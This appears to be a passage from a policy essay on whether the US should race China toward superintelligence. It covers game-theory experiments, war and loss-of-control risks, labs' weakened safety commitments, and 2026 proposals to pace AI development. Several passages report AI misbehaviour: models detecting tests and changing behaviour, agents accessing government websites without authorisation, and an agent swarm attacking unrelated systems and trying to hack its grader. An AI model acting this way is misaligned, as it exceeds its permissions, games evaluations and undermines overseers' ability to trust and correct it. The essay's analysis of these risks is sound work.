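| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

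The seventh model, another version of Gemini, fell between the two in the table. The averages don't show how differently the players chose their moves. The best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do was their rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano, it was how far ahead or behind the model was, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. People also differed from one another much more than most of the models varied from race to race.

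Some AI models may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a round had changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. When the researchers kept the rules but changed the story around them, its share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. If a government used such a model to predict how China would behave, the predictions might depend more on the wording of the question than on China.

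In both experiments, only the winner could suffer a setback, so a rival's recklessness endangered no one else. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that would hurt both sides, which the case for restraint depends on. Every player also faced a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition. And people playing online for small sums may behave very differently from officials deciding whether to risk a war.

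### What the payoffs can't settle

No model can show which game America and China are playing, because researchers choose the payoffs. A researcher who thinks uncontrolled superintelligence is very unlikely will put in a low expected harm and find that both countries should race, while one who thinks it is likely will find that both should hold back. Both can do the mathematics correctly. They disagree about how AI will behave and how much a lead is worth, and studying game theory gives no special insight into either question.

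The two governments may disagree about this too. Suppose *d* is really 1.5 and *D* is really 2, as in the trust dilemma above, but Chinese leaders think the risk of catastrophe is close to zero. They will believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so they will race. America then does better by racing as well, even though it understands the danger. Convincing China's leaders that the danger is real would help America more than either racing or promising to hold back. The same is true if the roles are reversed. Most of the models leave this problem out by assuming both sides see the same risks and rewards.

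These models also treat each country as one person with consistent goals, which Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation of their own work. An American president faces an election within four years, and may care more about a boom in data centres now than about a catastrophe under a successor. Companies compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals, and an agency that buys AI weapons may want different things from one that tests AI for safety. A country can therefore race even when restraint would be better for it as a whole, because the people who decide gain from racing and others bear most of the risk.

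## What does racing do to safety and to the risk of war?

A race to superintelligence would probably increase the risk of both war and loss of control. Competition has already led companies to weaken some of their safety commitments, though the evidence suggests that the pressure came more from rivalry between American companies than from rivalry with China.

### A prize worth attacking for

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, without defending them, two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over all others, and the second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that anyone who holds these assumptions should fear the race, because a country could win only by avoiding three dangers: a war to stop its project, loss of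 control of the finished system, and the collapse of its own democracy.

Their argument about war has four steps:

1. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power requires the ability to defeat its nuclear deterrent.
2. A government that expects its rival to gain this ability will see the rival's project as a threat to its survival.
3. It has to act before the project succeeds, because afterwards it will be too weak.
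4. It may decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories is less dangerous than waiting, since the other side might not respond with nuclear weapons.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways America might avoid such an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then America would have no need to race. America might hide its progress, but a project of this size would need enormous data centres, and spies stole secrets even from the original Manhattan Project. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

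They dismiss the first possibility too quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted America to race even though he thought China had not yet grasped the importance of AGI. A bigger problem is that attacking requires much more confidence than racing. A Chinese leader who saw a 20 percent chance that superintelligence would leave China defenceless would have good reason to pay for research, but much less reason to bomb a nuclear power.

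Rendall and colleagues also see reasons why a preventive attack might not happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so officials may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not stop the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But America risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

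The danger would therefore be greatest late in the race, just as the leader pulled away. This complicates Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use some of it to work on safety. If America paused for six months during an intelligence explosion, China would have six months in which it knew it was losing and could still do something about it. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume America could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm.

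A war might be more likely to start over Taiwan than with a surprise attack on an American data centre. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen existing tensions and make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. If Beijing believed that compute would decide who dominated the world, it could blockade Taiwan to cut off America's supply of chips. Export controls may also give China less reason to hold back, because it would lose less if a war destroyed factories that can't sell it their best chips. But Taiwan was a possible cause of war long before modern AI, so it is hard to say how much a race would add to the risk.

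Racing could also lead to war by accident. Rendall and colleagues expect it to speed up the automation of warfare, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country falling behind might even let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. Secret cyberattacks are another danger because a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its forces, and both sides might then expect to win.

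### Losing control, or controlling too much

Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is worse, and also more likely, if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat its makers. Such an advantage would probably require a very fast leap in ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. A fast leap would make loss of control more likely because researchers would have little time to find new ways of controlling AI, and the old ones might not work on a far more capable system. Racing would add to the danger by drawing money and people away from safety research.

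A government might accept this risk anyway, as one of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows. In it, the US government believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if America holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad for America as losing control of its own, whether or not China can control it. A government that cares only about its own country's survival will choose the 10 percent risk, even though loss of control could kill people everywhere. Katzke and Futerman reply that an agreement could make China much less likely to build superintelligence, so their case against racing depends on whether China would also hold back.

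Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Schmidt and Wang both did a lot to promote the race with China, so it is hard to dismiss them as opponents of it.

Even a superintelligence that obeyed every order could end American democracy. The few company executives or security officials who controlled it would have the same advantage over other Americans as America had over other countries, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman suggest that such a system should put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as we might want a soldier to refuse an illegal command. Much of this danger would exist without a race, because even a slow and careful project would give somebody enormous power. Racing adds to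 it because working out these principles takes time and public debate, while developers in a race have to work quickly and have a reason to keep Congress and the public uninformed.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four possible futures by rating the risks of each. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

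| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harm such as global dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Moving AI development from lightly regulated companies to a government project would reduce the risk of misuse, because the government could keep dangerous models away from terrorists. But Barnett and Scher think it would increase the risk of war and dictatorship.

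### Has competition already lowered safety?

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive saw no point in promises that bound only Anthropic while "competitors are blazing ahead".

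Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise had an escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on its models' risks. They disliked the change at first, but came to think that honesty was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

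Before the change, Anthropic had committed to protecting its future models with stronger security, meant to stop foreign governments from stealing them. It now only recommends this level of security to the industry as a whole, although it also plans ambitious research on security. Competition has therefore weakened a commitment that would have made it harder for China to steal American models.

Anthropic's competitors probably influenced this decision more than China did. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it blamed ambiguous test results, safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone, and a political climate hostile to regulation, but it didn't mention China. China may still have influenced the decision indirectly, because Anthropic also complained that government policy had shifted towards AI competitiveness, and fear of China helped cause that shift.

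The new policy commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if the risks require it and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This fits Anthropic's view that a long lead makes caution easier. But the competitors include American companies, so a two-year lead over China wouldn't trigger the commitment if OpenAI were two months behind.

OpenAI faced similar pressure in 2025. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that safety testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days to examine o3, a newer reasoning model. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Both articles name Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) also mentions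 DeepSeek, so Chinese competition may have added to the pressure.

Shorter testing isn't always worse, and OpenAI said that month that it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent improvements to its models. But people involved in testing o3 told the Financial Times that the work had become less thorough. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a release by either a Chinese or an American company could give it a reason to do so.

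Rivalry with China has affected safety most directly in Washington. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that an AI "cold war" was "pushing leaders to sideline concerns about the dangers of powerful AI models", according to an extract in Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China*. In one specific example of this broad claim, David Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI by pointing to DeepSeek.

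Some of the most important safety decisions are hard for outsiders to see. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that companies often haven't put safeguards on the models they use internally (reported in Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). This matters because companies would use such models to automate AI research. But competition isn't necessarily the reason safeguards are missing, since a company might also neglect them to save money or effort.

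A company can slow down even when its rivals are close behind. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. It then delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had also said it doubted that the industry could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). But it slowed down after things had gone wrong, and at a time when the heads of other leading companies were also calling for restraint.

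### The missile gap

America has badly misjudged a race before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have about 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his winning 1960 presidential campaign.

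America was ahead in missiles. Its spy satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by September 1961 intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four. America already had dozens of intercontinental missiles, as well as missile submarines and a much larger bomber force.

The mistake had lasting effects. Alarm after Sputnik helped persuade America to place nuclear missiles in Italy and Turkey, and Kennedy sped up missile production soon after taking office. By 1967 America had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on submarines. Eisenhower had already planned many of these. But Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that America would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

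Khrushchev, whose country was in fact far behind America, sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. He wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, but he was probably also responding to America's lead and its missiles in Turkey. The Soviet Union then built missiles much faster, and by about 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than America. The mistaken belief that the Soviets were ahead had helped to cause their buildup. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that false claims about China could similarly lead China to race to superintelligence.

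Rendall and colleagues liken technology companies' lobbying today to past cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force's estimates seem to be one such case. But America is less likely to make the same mistake about China's current AI models, because many of them are free to download and test. It could more easily be wrong about China's intentions or about a secret project. Such a mistake might last longer than the missile gap did, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its computers are doing.

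The comparison also fails because AI, unlike missiles, could help build its own successors, which is why Chris Brose thinks a lost lead in AI would be harder to recover. If he is right, underestimating China could be much more dangerous than underestimating the Soviet Union would have been. But overestimating China could also be more dangerous than overestimating the Soviet Union was, because the extra missiles were never fired in war, whereas a superintelligence built in needless haste could do enormous harm without anyone ordering it to.

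### Could racing make AI safer?

If America held back while China raced on, America would be the country that feared being at its rival's mercy, and by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning it might attack China. American restraint therefore makes this kind of war less likely only if China isn't racing or would also hold back.

Safety researchers also need advanced models to study. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often detect a test and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Researchers couldn't study this in a model too weak to detect the test. This is a good reason for careful companies to stay near the frontier, but researchers also need time with each model. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models could help people make biological weapons. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic says such studies take so long that more powerful models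 are available by the time they finish.

Finally, a company can lose customers by selling unsafe products. In January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made an estimated three million sexualised images of women and children within days. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned it, and the European Union opened an investigation into X, the social media platform that includes Grok, according to *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026). The risk of lost sales, bans and investigations gives companies a reason to prevent harm that customers and governments can see, but much less reason to be careful with models they use only for their own research, where loss of control might begin.

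## Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

America would probably stay ahead of China after a slowdown of a few months, but probably not after one of a year or two, unless something slowed China too. Dario Amodei, whose call for pacing started the September 2026 dispute, hopes to gain a year or two. The measures he has proposed since then would take up much less time.

Public alarm about AI was already high when Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Four days earlier, on September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction, according to Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026). Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew about 170 million views.

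### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build the next generation of AI. He thinks this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

His other reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack into the "grader" evaluating its performance. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) describes the incident as an attempt to cheat on a test by hacking various companies.

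The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways nobody intended, but his forecast is much less certain because it depends on how quickly AI and computer security improve.

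Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 and still thinks it would have made little sense then. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers have something to study. He believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

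His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
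3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei thinks the slowdown by American companies must be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, because otherwise Chinese projects "will pull ahead" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He also wants Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling, distillation and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He believes these measures could widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

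Amodei therefore agrees that America would lose its lead if it showed too much restraint, but he thinks it can show some and still stay ahead.

### Support, and Trump's reply

Musk answered the essay with "Dario is right". Altman, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and more than 1,000 researchers also backed a slowdown. Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, but Jensen Huang dismissed the risks as overblown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

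Trump answered the next day that "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that AI might need some regulation but gave no details, and said that winning would help address the risks, Superville and Tang report. But he soon called the warnings "a hoax", wrote that the only safeguard America needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", and described the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

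Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks instead suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies get rules written that keep smaller competitors out. The same rules can't both ruin Anthropic and protect it, and if Trump is right that they would ruin it, the executives who ask for them are more likely to be sincere.

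Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This is hard to reconcile with Trump's warning, because a voluntary slowdown would help China as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Sacks could reply that one cautious company doesn't slow the whole country, but then it also doesn't achieve the slowdown at the frontier that Amodei wants.

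Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but he also said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. He proposed that industry leaders and politicians meet to work it out.

Leavy (2026) makes the most specific case for this charge in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He argues that a country could win the race by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and he thinks the plan threatens America's chances of both. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it, so he expects inspections and tests to stop American companies from publishing such models. He notes that China is already ahead in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months.

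But China gained that popularity while American companies were working at full speed, and the best American models are already closed. American companies could also keep publishing weaker models that pass the tests. Leavy's worry about superintelligence is more serious, because a long enough slowdown would let China build it first.

### What the government did

In June 2026 the Trump administration banned two leading American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. America kept its lead, which shows that it can delay a release briefly without falling behind China. But the ban is weak evidence about the effects of slower development, because a company can continue its research while it waits to sell a model.

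On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), so the term's use in the November chip rule doesn't mean officials had come to expect superintelligence soon.

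Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal obstacle. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

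Several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of a secret deal. But if they agreed on how fast to improve their products, that would come much closer to what antitrust law forbids. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid this problem.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polling from before the dispute suggests that most Americans would accept slower progress in return for safety. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, surveyed more than 3,000 adults in April and May 2025. Eighty percent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, while 9 percent said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules.

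That question didn't mention foreign competition. A June 2024 poll of about 1,000 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, came closer by offering a choice between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. About three-quarters of both Republicans and Democrats preferred the careful approach. But the question described this approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who feared China had a reason to choose it too.

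Neither poll included a question about whether people would still want to slow down if China took the lead as a result. The polls are good evidence that voters don't demand speed regardless of the consequences, but we can't infer much from them about how much of the lead voters would give up.

### A year or two from a lead of months

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he also says America can't safely slow down by more than its lead, which most estimates put at three to nine months. Even if America had the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, a slowdown of the same length would use up all of it.

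Pacing by itself doesn't solve this problem. Suppose America is six months ahead and, at its present speed, two years from AI so capable that a failure could be catastrophic. China, at the same speed, would get there in 30 months. If America stopped for six months, or worked at 80 percent of its present speed throughout, it would get there at the same time as China. Slowing down gradually doesn't give America any more time than stopping, but it is still better because America could speed up again if China turned out to be closer than it seemed.

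Tighter chip controls could give America more time by slowing China. In the same example, if the controls reduced China's speed by a sixth, China would need 36 months and America could spend a year on safety. There is good evidence that a shortage of chips holds Chinese companies back. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Gregory Allen of CSIS cites Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the most severe problem and that tighter controls would widen the gap with America. Chan, however, attributes the shortage partly to a lack of capital, which export controls don't affect.

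The controls may also work too slowly. Amodei fears a disastrous swarm within 6 to 12 months, but expects his measures to widen the lead over three to five years. If America were six months from the dangerous level of ability, the controls would have to cut China's speed by a third immediately to give America its extra year. That seems unlikely, because China already owns many chips and new controls wouldn't take them away.

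American policy hasn't consistently moved toward Amodei's position either. In January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Yet the Commerce Department has approved large sales of such chips.

### Would China slow down too?

If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies might slow down too, even if they didn't choose to, because they learn so much from American models. In the simplified illustration of copying given earlier, the leader doubles its ability every 3.6 months, and a follower that only copies settles about 3.5 months behind. If the leader took twice as long to double its ability, the follower would settle about 4.1 months behind. It could never overtake the leader, because it would have nothing more advanced to copy.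 But the leader would be only about 1.5 times as capable as the follower, instead of twice.

The result is different if the follower can also make progress by itself. Suppose China's own research could sustain half America's original speed. If America slowed to half speed, China would draw level, and if America slowed any further, China would pull ahead.

How long America could safely slow down therefore depends on how fast Chinese companies could advance without new American models to learn from. The accusations of distillation against Moonshot suggest that some of them rely heavily on American models. But Chinese labs also do their own research, and nobody knows how much they would slow down without new American models. It would be reckless to plan a two-year slowdown on the assumption that they only copy.

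A deliberate Chinese slowdown would be far more valuable, because America could then slow down by more than its lead. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted American officials to discuss pacing AI development with China at a dialogue in September. It argued that recent incidents had created an opening that it would be foolish not to test. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

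Beijing's first response to Amodei was discouraging. China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI", and an industry commentator, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei asked for China's cooperation while trying to restrict its access to chips (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Rivals can limit their trade and still agree to avoid a disaster, but Amodei's two ways of gaining time work against each other, because Chinese officials who see pacing as part of a plan to hold China back have less reason to join in.

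Some Chinese researchers feel the same pressure to race that American ones do. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models would develop anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He added that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. This is only one researcher's blog post, but it suggests that an American lead makes some Chinese researchers want to work faster.

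### The November proposals

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He now wants a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

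The law would let the government block both the release and the internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. This partly answers an objection in Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf pointed out that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks severely.

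Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

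*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time these waits would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
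| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland expects delaying pretraining to gain only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Each of his figures is the middle of a wide range. The first row assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal.

If Lifland is roughly right, America could observe the legal waiting period and keep its lead. A two-month delay is shorter than even the lowest common estimate of the lead, and a five-month delay is shorter than most estimates of the lead on difficult work. But the wait would provide far less time than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. He would let a government agency extend it substantially, and each extension would use up more of the lead.

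Ordinary safety rules would slow America even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. If that means 2 percent more development time, the delay would be about two weeks over two years. The estimate is rough, but the actual delay would have to be many times longer to erase America's lead.

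Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any lead America is likely to have, so only an international agreement can provide enough time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as America could without losing.

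Amodei and Lifland would therefore accept much the same limit if China refused to cooperate. They disagree about whether a few months of extra caution would make AI acceptably safe, and about whether to pause before China has agreed to anything. A pause might persuade Beijing that America was sincere, but America would start using up its lead before it knew whether the pause had worked.

### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

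A large lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. Amodei argued for this in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. If America were two years ahead, he said, it could spend six months of that lead on safety and still be in front, but if the two countries were level, nothing would stop either from rushing. Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of a lead depends on the same reasoning.

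The reasoning is sound, but a leader has several reasons to keep putting off the sacrifice. It loses ground immediately, while nobody can see the disaster it has prevented. It also can't be sure how large its lead is. Anthropic (2025) told Congress that DeepSeek's R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. If America had already spent nine of those 18 months on safety, the same 12-month loss would have left it three months behind.

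Companies have sometimes slowed down at their own commercial expense. Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months over safety concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points.

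The recent evidence is less impressive. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and in his newsletter he noted that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since imposed a wait on itself, but it is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait the company wants the law to require.

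Competition among American companies explains this better than hypocrisy does. If Anthropic slows down alone, it gives up its own lead over OpenAI and Google, however far ahead of China America is. A law that applied to all three companies would remove this problem, and America's lead over China would then limit how much they could slow down.

Such a law has a better chance in the next Congress, since Democrats will control both houses from January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). But Trump could veto it, and he has given no sign that he thinks the US should give up any of its lead.

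## Can the US compete with China and still agree limits with it?

America can compete with China and still agree limits with it, and has begun to do so. In 2024 the two countries agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and in 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But neither has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become, and nobody yet has a reliable way to verify such a limit.

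### Between racing and stopping

Gina Raimondo was Biden's commerce secretary when her department imposed the 2022 chip controls, which suggests she takes competition with China seriously. Raimondo (2026) argues in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* that America needs to "outcompete China on the technology itself" while working with China on the risks.

Airlines also compete for passengers but share what they learn from crashes, partly because a crash can frighten people away from flying with any airline. An AI disaster could hurt both countries, so each gains if the other avoids one.

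The US and China can easily compete on technology while cooperating on risk when the measure is a warning about a runaway AI agent, but this is much harder when the technology itself is the danger. If a superintelligence might escape human control, a limit on training would make both countries safer, but it would also restrict the competition Raimondo wants America to win. Even shared safety research could help a rival, because a method that makes AI agents more obedient also makes them more useful to an army.

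Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, put more emphasis on cooperation. They define a race as a contest for something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. They argue that AI is different on both counts. One person's use of a DeepSeek model doesn't stop anyone else from using it, and OpenAI can shut out Chinese users. They therefore compare AI competition to a stag hunt, also called the trust dilemma, in which hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

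In Babic and Wong's stag hunt, the reward for cooperating is partly profit from trade and partly preventing mistakes, such as overestimating the other side's threat or using AI recklessly in a conflict. They want international institutions that can settle disputes, and they expect middle powers such as Saudi Arabia, France and India to gain some bargaining power.

They are persuasive about trade and mistakes. But the fact that two countries can use the same model doesn't show that they are in a stag hunt. Two armies could run the same DeepSeek model, and the one that used it better would still gain at the other's expense. Even in a stag hunt, a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits goes hungry, so each country would still need to know what the other was doing.

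Rivals can agree limits on a race while they are still competing in it. Scott notes in *Beyond the Space Race* that the space race led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. America and the Soviet Union signed it more than two years before the first Moon landing. The treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit but left both countries free to race to the Moon.

### The case for dominance first

In June 2026, Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

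There is a good argument for this order of priorities. If China broke an agreement, a lead would give America time to respond before China overtook it. A lead also gives America bargaining power, because China's leaders would have little reason to accept limits that America wanted if China were ahead. Dario Amodei reasons similarly, and makes global coordination the last of his three steps.

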